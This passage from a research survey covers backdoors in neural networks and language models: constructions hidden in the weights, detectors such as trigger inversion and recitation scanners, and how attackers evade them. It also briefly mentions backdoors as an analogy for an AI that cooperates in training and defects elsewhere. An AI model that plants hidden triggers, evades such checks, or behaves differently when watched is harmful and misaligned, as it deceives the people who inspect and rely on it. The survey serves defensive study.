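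The secret is a pattern z that contains either 1 or −1 for each number in the input. Adding z to an input leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged. Suppose the first layer has a single output with weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, and z is (1, 1, 1, −1). Adding z changes the output by 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. The inputs (5, 2, 7, 3) and (6, 3, 8, 2) therefore both give 8.2, and every later layer computes the same result for both.

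The backdoor therefore makes two different inputs match unusually closely. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such matches to cause false positives or false negatives in a sensitive system. The attacker can't choose the model's answer or make two arbitrary photos match, because the two inputs must differ by the secret pattern. A developer could also use the pattern honestly, to prove who trained a model.

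The attacker chooses the pattern z first and then draws the random weights so that z almost cancels out. This hardly changes the distribution of the weights, because a large random matrix already has many patterns that nearly cancel. The method is more likely to produce matrices with more of these patterns, but under the right conditions nearly all matrices have about the same number. With unlimited computing power, a tester could find such a pattern by trying every possible one, but this would not prove that the weights were tampered with, since an ordinary random matrix contains such patterns too.

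An attacker with ordinary computers can't find a pattern nearly as good after the matrix has been drawn, unless they can solve hard lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the owner's advantage as the backdoor's strength, which is the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the largest difference the owner ever gets. The backdoor is useful only if its strength is above 1.

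The compression ratio n/m determines both secrecy and strength. If we ignore constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of later layers, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), and the strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm). The table shows the results for a network with 10,000 inputs.

| First-layer outputs (m) | Compression ratio (n/m) | Best test's advantage | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
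| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | about 10²⁷ |
| 400 | 25 | 0.20 | about 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 |

More compression helps the attacker because, with fewer outputs, more patterns nearly cancel by chance. A pattern the attacker adds therefore stands out less and can cancel more exactly. At a compression ratio of 10, the formula no longer guarantees the owner any advantage.

The best test squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. An honest matrix with 100 outputs and 10,000 inputs has an average total of 1,000,000. The backdoored one averages about 999,900, because each row has lost almost all of its component along z. Totals for honest matrices typically vary by about 1,400, so a shortfall of 100 is very hard to notice. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that no test can do much better, but this test's advantage over random guessing is still larger than cryptographers usually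 accept.

The researchers' demonstration used a network that turned small pictures of clothing into vectors for comparison, much as a face recognition model does. The network had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, a ratio of only about 3. At that ratio, the formulas guarantee neither good secrecy nor any strength. The researchers didn't use a classifier, because reducing a picture to ten scores would normally break the constraint on the later layers. They didn't calculate how detectable the backdoor in this model was.

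In separate tests with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted pattern cancelled hundreds of millions of times more exactly than the best pattern that three known algorithms found. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor this strong is no longer undetectable with unlimited computing power. They think it may still escape all efficient tests but haven't proved it.

### Obfuscation

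In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its behaviour stays the same but its workings become unreadable. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute x + x and the other 2 × x.

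Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that obfuscating a backdoored model isn't enough to hide the backdoor. Obfuscation's guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a backdoored model behaves differently from an honest one on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues add further cryptography to address this. They convert the network into a circuit of logical operations, insert the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network.

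In theory this works for many kinds of network, including language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical because it is so inefficient. They also note that the honest models in the comparison have to contain obfuscated circuits. If no honest developer releases such models, a defender could treat obfuscation as a warning sign.

### Directions the model has already learned

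A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have some internal direction that separates them. Eggen and colleagues build their backdoor along such a direction instead of a random one. They find the direction that best separates two classes, keep only its largest entries, and stretch the weights of one layer along it. They then compute a faint change to an image that pushes it from one class towards the other.

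The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on two kinds of network, using everyday photographs and medical images. The attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 9 percentage points. Neural Cleanse, a detector that works by trigger inversion, found none of the backdoors.

These success rates overstate the backdoor's effect, because the same altered images often fooled the original model too. Images altered to make a transformer mistake cars for trucks succeeded 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it. For two types of blood cell, however, the rate rose from 0% to 89%.

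Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can reliably detect the change to the weights. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not apply here because it needs random weights and a random secret direction, whereas training has shaped these weights and a defender could estimate the direction. The conjecture assumes the defender has neither a clean copy of the model nor the means to train one. With a clean copy, the defender would see that only the output layer had changed.

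### What remains unproved for large language models

None of these proofs shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a standard large language model from someone who inspects its weights. The signature construction could in principle be added to such a model, but it is proven undetectable only to someone who can query the model and not see its weights. The obfuscation approach applies to language models in theory, but no one could run it at a realistic model size.

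The sparse PCA theorem by Choudhary and colleagues doesn't depend on what the network is for, so the weights of a language model's last layers could hide a direction in the same way. The attacker would also need a trigger that pushes the model's internal vector along that direction. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, but can change text only by whole tokens. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether such triggers exist. Even if they do, the proof would still compare the backdoored model only with a noise-only copy.

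Language models don't meet the constraints of the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues either. A language model normally learns its token vectors during training instead of using a fixed random matrix, and its later layers aren't built to preserve distances.

Eggen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to build backdoors into transformer language models. No efficient method can trigger these backdoors without the key, even with access to all the weights. They are not fully undetectable, so inspecting the weights might reveal that something is there, but it would not give the defender an input that triggers the backdoor. Without such an input, the defender may be unable to find out what the payload is.

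## Searching a delivered model for a backdoor

A defender who has a model's weights can run the model and look for misbehaviour, or examine the weights without running it. Both are easier with something to compare the model against. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may have only the suspect copy. A company that knows which open model the copy came from can usually download the original as a reference model. If the company has also fine-tuned the original itself, it has several more trusted versions to compare.

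### Working backwards to the trigger

A defender who has only the suspect copy can try trigger inversion. For the digit reader that answers "0" whenever a black square is in the corner, the defender picks an answer, such as "8", and starts with a random patch. At each step, they calculate how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the score for "8" across many images, then adjust the patch to raise that score while keeping the patch as small as possible. They run this search for each of the ten answers.

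A patch that turns every digit into an "8" might have to cover 80 pixels. If the patches for nine of the digits are about that size but the one for "0" covers only 9 pixels, the model probably has a backdoor, and the small patch is roughly its trigger.

In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several improvements to trigger inversion that came out of the programme. One of them, K-Arm, concentrates on the answers whose patches are shrinking fastest instead of completing the search for every answer. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

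The search depends on the assumptions that the trigger is small, looks the same every time, works on almost any image and leads to one particular answer. These assumptions suited the early poisoning attacks, in which the attacker stamped one patch on many training images. Some later methods relax them. FeatureRE looks for a pattern in the model's activations as well as in the image, so it can find triggers such as a change of photographic style. TIJO searches for a trigger in an image and another in the accompanying text together, so it can handle backdoors that need both.

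TIJO raised the AUC for detecting such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

An attacker with weight access can build a backdoor that fits none of these assumptions, for example one triggered by a person's own face or a digital signature.

Trigger inversion can also find a "trigger" in a clean model. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may label anything on grass a cow, so a patch of grass works much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to filter them out by checking whether the trigger relies on the same features that normally separate the original class from the target class. It improved the accuracy of existing scanners by 2% to 41%. An attacker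 can exploit a natural trojan too, so flagging one is not entirely a false alarm.

### Getting a language model to recite its poison

Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be changed by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) narrows the search for a trigger by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, often more strongly than the clean ones.

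In the first of its four steps, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. The model often writes something close to a training example, including the trigger. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.

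In the second step, the scanner collects the strings that recur in the outputs. In the third, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the candidate largely on its own, with the words of the question drawing little on it.
- The model becomes unusually certain about what to write next.
- The answer differs sharply from the model's normal one.

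Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on further questions. For a backdoor with a fixed payload, it raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

The defender doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that substitute words could activate backdoors. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers may be less common in edited models. The AI editor that Liu and colleagues tested was told to keep similar strings from triggering its backdoors, and it largely succeeded.

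### What the 36 detections cover

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence over and over, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the recited text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. One of those five detections came from a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

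All 41 models had the same backdoor, with the same trigger and payload, but they differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned. That gives a model far more to memorise than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues placed among billions of tokens, so a backdoor planted in pre-training might leak much less.

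The last step of the method requires some knowledge of the payload, although the team describes the method as needing none. The team tested for the fixed sentence by comparing answers for similarity, and for the insecure code by running a program that finds security flaws. A defender who doesn't know what to expect would have to choose a suitable test for each kind of payload. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed payloads and should be one part of a wider defence.

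If a backdoor's trigger is a topic, the model may have no distinctive text to recite. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the recitation step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have activated the backdoor.

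Other methods that need only the suspect model have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the defender already knows the payload and wants to find which situations trigger it. Their method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* further trains a poisoned model with reinforcement learning until it can output its own trigger.

### What a reference model adds

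A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the delivered copy. Most suppliers say their copy is fine-tuned, so the defender expects some difference and has to work out what the changes do.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how different an edit can look in a model's behaviour and in its weights. In a project called Neural Sentinel, Tanveer inserted backdoors into language models and then tried to find them. The backdoor in Phi-2 changed 6,092 of the model's 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%, and its payload was one short word.

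Tanveer compared the edited and original models on eight ordinary prompts. Both models gave the same most likely next token at every position tested. The average difference between their predictions was 0.000015, where zero means identical. The difference was 0.057 between two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds, but GPT-2 is a different model, so this gives only a rough idea of what is normal. Eight prompts are also too few to show that the edited model behaves normally in general.

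The edit was obvious in the weights. Tanveer measured how far each row of each matrix had moved from the original and compared that with the other rows. The most extreme row in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above the average. A very small edit can be easy to find this way because nearly everything around it is unchanged.

Phi-2 was also the most successful case. Tanveer tried to insert the short payload into 18 models, and 8 of them produced it exactly in the main runs, although a few of the other runs were incomplete. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in behaviour. Three of the six did not produce the payload when tested again. Another, Phi-4-mini, could barely predict ordinary text after the edit. An attempt to make Phi-2 write a tool-use request, a more dangerous payload, failed.

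### Why a scanner can sort models but not approve them

Neural Sentinel also includes a scanner that can work without a reference model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and places the most promising tokens in realistic conversations. It then checks the model's output for requests to run a program, download a file or take similar action, without carrying them out. In one edited model, six tokens produced requests to open the computer's calculator.

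The scanner gives one of three verdicts. The table shows its results on 22 models.

| Model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

All four "backdoored" verdicts were correct, and each came with a token and an output that an investigator could check. An organisation with many models to examine could sensibly use these verdicts for triage, starting with the flagged models.

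The scanner rated none of the 22 models "clean", so a buyer who accepted only that verdict would have rejected them all. A buyer who also accepted "suspicious" models would have taken the 17 without backdoors and the fifth backdoored one. The scanner rated models without backdoors "suspicious" because rare tokens often produce odd activations in them too, and it flags any oddity that is unexplained.

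Even the triage result is weaker than it looks, because Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, and several of the five backdoored ones were variants of a single Llama model. The scanner also gives its strongest verdict only to outputs that request an action, so it would not give that verdict to a model whose payload was a false answer or a slanted summary.

### Comparing a suspect with honest fine-tunes

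Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a defender needs to know which changes are normal. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, learns this from about five clean fine-tunes of the same original model, without ever running the suspect model.

One search method starts by finding which tokens are most affected by the difference between the suspect model's weights and a trusted version's. If ΔW is the difference in one matrix, and x is the vector that represents a token when it reaches that matrix, then the strength of the effect is the length of ΔWx. In the earlier example of a rank-one edit, ΔW had the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). It turns the edited key (0, 1) into (3, 0), which has length 3, and turns (1, 0) into zero.

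On its own, this measurement is of little use, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. When Khilar ranked all tokens by it for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the results had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore measures each token's effect in the clean fine-tunes too, and calculates

z = (σ − μ) / s

where σ is the token's effect in the suspect, and μ and s are its average and standard deviation in the clean comparisons. Suppose a common word has an effect of 20 in the suspect, with an average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. A rare word with an effect of only 8, an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a z of 5, so it ranks higher. Khilar tried both versions on three of the backdoors. The raw measurement found none of the triggers, and the standardised one found all three.

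The main test used two small models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and GPT-2-medium with 355 million. Khilar fine-tuned them to answer questions about capital cities and to agree with a user's wrong suggestion when a trigger phrase was present. In all 14 backdoors, which used six phrases between them, the highest-scoring token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. Khilar chose the main measurement before choosing these phrases, so the method is less likely to have been tuned to them.

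An attacker who knew how the test worked was able to defeat it. With both of the triggers tried, the top-ranked token was no longer part of the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not fall. The test combines several rankings from different parts of the network, and in each of these models at least one ranking still put the trigger first. A defender who checked more candidates might therefore find it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause on clean models.

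False alarms depend on how the clean models were trained. An early version of the test flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate than the fine-tunes used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms.

The score also reflects traces of the trigger rather than the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the test uses to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. One model whose backdoor had stopped working still gave the correct trigger token.

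### From poisoned models to edited ones

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as did Khilar. Tanveer made a direct but very small comparison of three versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model: one edited, one poisoned and one honestly fine-tuned. Tanveer checked each for unusual differences from the original weights, then separately ran a simplified version of Microsoft's recitation step, with 39 outputs per model.

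| Version | Weight matrices changed | Most extreme row (standard deviations) | Weight test | Outputs that contained the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 3 | 20.4 | Flagged | 0 of 39 |
| Poisoned | 196 | 14.6 | Flagged | 31 of 39 |
| Honestly fine-tuned | 196 | 14.1 | Flagged | No comparable result |

The recitation test exposed the poisoned model's payload, though not its trigger, and revealed nothing about the edited model. One likely reason is that the edited model wasn't trained on poisoned examples, so it had none to memorise. The test covered only one model of each kind, which is too few to establish a general rule, and Tanveer reports that an edit to a different part of the model leaked differently. But Microsoft's scanner takes all its candidate triggers from recited text, so its 36 detections are weak evidence of how it would do on edited models. Its later steps, which measure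 how a model reacts to a trigger, might still work if the defender got candidates from somewhere else.

The weight test flagged all three versions, including the honest one, because it detected changes to the weights but not their effects. The edited version did stand out in having only three changed matrices, since fine-tuning usually alters far more. But an attacker could obscure this difference by also fine-tuning the model honestly, which would change many other matrices.

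Khilar's method might carry over better, because a rank-one edit acts mainly on one key, which is the sort of change the method looks for. However, the method reads only some of a model's weights, and Khilar did not try it on an edited model.

Hong and colleagues found that handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers could escape detectors made for poisoning. Zeng and colleagues later designed a detector for edited models, but tested it on only one kind of edit. So far, a detector's success on poisoned models is weak evidence that it will work on edited ones, and the same is true from one kind of edit to another.

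### How much a detector's score is worth

In TrojAI, research teams submitted detectors to be run on test models that NIST kept secret. The final report, published in January 2026, concludes that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Examining weights directly was faster and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available for comparison, but it did much worse on large, complex models. Detectors built for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another and needed considerable work to adapt.

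In tests, backdoors were significantly easier to find in models fine-tuned from the same original than in models trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so even two clean ones differ almost everywhere, while fine-tuned copies of one original differ much less. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could, but it fine-tuned all its language models because training them from scratch cost too much.

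Model size may be the most serious problem for methods that examine weights. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters whose AUC was 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's own test has not been tried on models with more than 0.5 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues suggest that a network with many more parameters than its task requires has room for a backdoor to be hidden among weights that matter little.

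On language models, they conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be abstract concepts. That seems too strong for simple backdoors. One TrojAI team scored strings by how strongly a model had memorised them, and in one round of tests this perfectly separated the backdoored language models from the clean ones. Microsoft's scanner, published the following month, also relies on memorisation. The conclusion that traditional methods are obsolete seems more plausible for triggers that are topics, given the Harry Potter result.

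Published detectors are hard to compare. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that studies of defences differ widely in their experiments, measures of success and assumptions about the attacker. Detectors can also perform worse on new models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, and each caught fewer than the team had expected from the original papers.

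Testing a detector on only a few clean models is another weakness, because most models on a public site are presumably clean. Suppose that one upload in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 uploads, it would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be real. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is too small to show whether its scanner would do better or worse than this, because a detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

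## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

An owner can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method, published in 2025 at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, works even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. It doesn't require the weights or the trigger, but it covers only tasks with a simple mathematical structure.

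### Asking about other inputs instead

Suppose a model should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 3 and give the last two digits. The right answer for 7 is 21, but 7 is the trigger, so the model answers 90. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 40 and 47 instead of 7. The model answers 20 and 41, and the difference is 21, the right answer for 7.

This works because the task is linear, meaning that the right answer for x + r is the right answer for x plus the right answer for r. Sums start again from 0 after 99, so x + r, like r, is equally likely to be any of the hundred numbers, whatever x is. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, each question has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x is the trigger.

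The defender repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. The chance that most of the estimates are wrong is below 1 in 10,000 with five estimates and below 1 in a billion with 15. The protection holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, as long as they can't predict r.

Randomised smoothing, an older defence, also queries the model on several inputs, but only ones close to x. An attacker who has chosen x in advance can corrupt the model's outputs everywhere near x with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Drawing random inputs from the whole input range avoids this problem.

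The subtraction trick fails when inputs have limits, as pixel values do. Adding r to x can then give an input outside the allowed range, and x + r is no longer equally likely to be any allowed input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line from x, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range. Suppose the points are 2 and 3 units from x and the model outputs 7 and 9 for them. The output rises by 2 per unit, so at x it should be 3. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

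Small errors grow in the process. If the model had returned 7.1 instead of 7, the estimate for x would have been 3.3, so an error of 0.1 would have become 0.3. With many inputs, the random points tend to lie far from x, and the basic method can multiply errors by about 20 times the number of inputs. A refined version does somewhat better if the noise in the true answers is not adversarial.

### Which tasks the theorems cover

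The theorems cover tasks whose right answers are close to one of three kinds of function, of which linear functions are the simplest. For polynomials, which can also multiply inputs together, the defender needs more points on each line, and errors grow much faster. For a quadratic function of 100 inputs, the proven bound on the growth is around 160,000, ignoring constants.

The third kind takes a list of entries that are each 1 or −1. A parity is the product of some of the entries, and any function of such lists is a weighted sum of parities. The theorem requires every weight to be either zero or at least some minimum, which is true of small decision trees, for example. If the minimum is 0.5 and the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker could have shifted each weight by at most 0.17. Weights that should be zero therefore stay below 0.17, and the others stay above 0.33. The defender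 can query the model to find out which weights should be nonzero, and the answer is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then measures those weights again on trusted examples and uses the new values to build a clean model.

All three theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole allowed range. Photographs are not spread this way, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise.

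The theorems do not cover language tasks, for the same reason and, more basically, because nobody knows a rule that gives the right answer to one question from the answers to other, random texts. Subtraction is such a rule for linear functions. A random string of tokens is gibberish, and a model's accuracy on real questions does not show how it handles gibberish. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that discovers such rules automatically, but for individual mathematical functions used inside networks, not for whole tasks.

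Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can beat training from scratch on every task. If the right answers follow no pattern, the answers for other inputs can't help determine the answer for x. The researchers leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks have enough structure for the method to work. So far, it is most reliable on tasks that the customer could most easily learn without outside help. For example, a bank whose loan decisions were close to linear could fit its own model to a few thousand past loans instead of hiring a firm it doesn't trust.

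### Flagging a triggered input as it arrives

A defender may not need the right answer if they can tell that an input is suspicious and refuse to act on it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks an honest model from a known class of models, along with the distribution that inputs come from.
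2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger and may differ from the honest model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the honest model with a random input, or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender can read the whole model and has to say which pair it is.

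The attacker must choose the honest model before learning the trigger. Suppose every model in the class outputs "yes" on exactly one of a million inputs. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could pick an honest model that outputs "yes" on the trigger and a backdoored one that outputs "yes" on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a model with a "yes" at one random input, along with an unrelated input to check, so no test could do better than guessing. When the honest model is chosen first, it almost certainly outputs "no" on the trigger, so the backdoored model has to output "yes" there to differ from it. The defender can then flag any input that gets a "yes".

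With unlimited computing time, the best possible defender wins with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here Θ hides a constant factor, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" have a VC dimension of 1. Any single number can get either label, but no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

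If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, up to a constant factor. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the guarantee may be no better than guessing. A backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to catch in this game because the attacker has to pick a more unusual model to get such a narrow exception.

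The defence that achieves this bound trains new models on the suspect model's answers. If the backdoor changes the answer on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 has at most a 20% chance of including one of those inputs. A model trained on that sample will therefore probably answer an input containing the trigger as if there were no backdoor. The defender trains many such models on separate samples and flags the input if their majority answer differs from the suspect model's.

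The exact method takes far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of models can be learned efficiently from examples, it can also be defended efficiently, though the reverse is not always true.

### Where the defence fails, and where it is almost free

For general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation, no efficient defence exists if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the proof, the honest model's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored model contains an altered copy of the key that works on every input except the trigger, and it stores the opposite of the honest model's answer for the trigger. The attacker obfuscates both models with the same kind of technique that Kalavasis and colleagues used to hide backdoors. The defender can't tell which answer is correct for the trigger, so they can't check the model's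 answer.

A large enough neural network can represent such a circuit, so no efficient defence works for all networks. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a circuit, and the theorem does not establish whether the networks people actually train can be defended.

Decision trees are much easier to protect. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are spread evenly, about one in a billion reaches any particular leaf that is 30 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to use a leaf that deep. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one random input in a million to leaves of that depth, so the defender can flag every input that reaches one. The check needs no training and takes no longer than running the tree once.

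Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like to find others, but the obvious extension to formulas built from AND and OR operations, which is to look for operations that receive an unusual combination of inputs, fails. They give an example of a backdoored formula in which every operation receives only common combinations, even on the trigger.

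### Whether a random trigger fits a chosen victim

An attacker who targets one person doesn't choose that person at random, but the assumption may still be reasonable if the choice has nothing to do with the model. Suppose someone downloads a face recognition model and edits it to miss a particular fugitive. As in the game, the honest model exists first, outside events then determine the target, and the backdoored model comes last. The attack by Zehavi and colleagues also works on almost anyone, as the game requires.

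The assumption of a random trigger fits worse when the attacker can choose among targets. If a detector misses 1% of random triggers, an attacker with one fixed target has a 1% chance of getting past it. An attacker who would accept any of 1,000 people as the target could expect the detector to fail for about ten of them, and could test in advance to find them. A rare string or a digital signature fits even worse, because it doesn't come from the distribution of ordinary inputs. The developer of the original model can also plan the trigger and the honest model together, which the order of the game forbids.

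Goldwasser and colleagues assume the opposite, that the attacker can choose the input but not the task. This better fits an attack on a chosen person, but their theorems don't extend to anything like face recognition.

Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem. They study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate in training and stop cooperating elsewhere. Nothing would make the trigger random in that case, so they doubt that defences based on retraining would carry over to it.

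### Fine-tuning and pruning as removal

For large models, owners mostly have to rely on fine-tuning and pruning, which come with no proof that they work. The survey of fine-tuning by Li and colleagues concludes that later fine-tuning easily overwrites poisoned backdoors, while backdoors made by changing the weights directly persist. Results for handcrafted backdoors and BadEdit were more mixed, and a newer comparison doesn't resolve the disagreement.

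Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, put backdoors into three small language models, then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, the task the backdoors targeted. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this fine-tuning. P-Trojan is their own attack.

| Model | Poisoning, ordinary trigger | Weight edit (BadEdit) | Poisoning, P-Trojan |
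|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% | 100% → 100% |

The edited backdoors may never have worked in the two larger models, even though they look durable there. Cui and colleagues followed the original BadEdit setup, in which the payload was the answer "negative". If about half of the test reviews were negative, a model with no backdoor would also score around 50%, but Cui and colleagues don't report that baseline.

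P-Trojan is stronger evidence because it is a poisoned backdoor that survived fine-tuning completely. The attacker uses the model's weights to search for trigger tokens that make learning the payload change the model in a similar direction to learning the ordinary task. When the buyer later trains the model on the ordinary task, each step tends to reinforce the backdoor too. How long a backdoor lasts therefore seems to depend more on whether the attacker designed it to last than on whether it came from poisoning or editing.

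The buyer's efforts to preserve the model's existing skills also help the attacker. When Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics alone, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews to 81%. When they mixed in clean film reviews to protect that accuracy, the backdoor's success rate returned to 100%.

Khilar found that a full pass of clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate of small poisoned models at 99%. A rank-one edit aimed at the trigger passed the removal test on 14 of 17 models, but the defender has to find part of the trigger first.

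Even after a removal method disables a backdoor's original trigger, a similar trigger may still work. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) applied six removal methods to image classifiers with seven kinds of trained-in backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to between 2% and 57%, depending on the method. They then searched for a faint change to the trigger that would revive the backdoor, and raised the averages to between 85% and 98%.

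Part of that revival is unrelated to the backdoor. The same search reached 85% on CIFAR-10 models that had never had a backdoor, because faint patterns can fool ordinary classifiers too. On a harder set of photographs, the gap between repaired and clean models was wider (71% versus 40%), which suggests that part of the backdoor remained.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether fine-tuning or pruning has removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning doesn't remove a backdoor in the architecture or the chat template, and it can do harm, because the data traps built by Feng and Tramèr capture private records during fine-tuning.

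### Signatures and family records

A buyer who can trust the supplier has less need to repair the model. A signature lets the buyer check that the files come from the supplier they name. The supplier signs a list of the files' hashes, and the buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even a single weight since the signing, the check fails. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models, but users are still far from being able to rely on signing.

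A signature shows who supplied a file, not how the model behaves. It would stop a stranger from passing off an edited copy as the developer's own, and it would expose an altered chat template if the signed list included that file. It would not stop a dishonest insider or contractor. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the weights before anyone distributes them, and if that happens before the signing, the supplier signs the altered file. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned pages would likewise sign the poisoned model. A signature also does not protect against a Rowhammer attack.

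The original developer's signature no longer applies once a model is converted, for example by quantization, because the contents change. Whoever converts the model can sign the result, but the buyer then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

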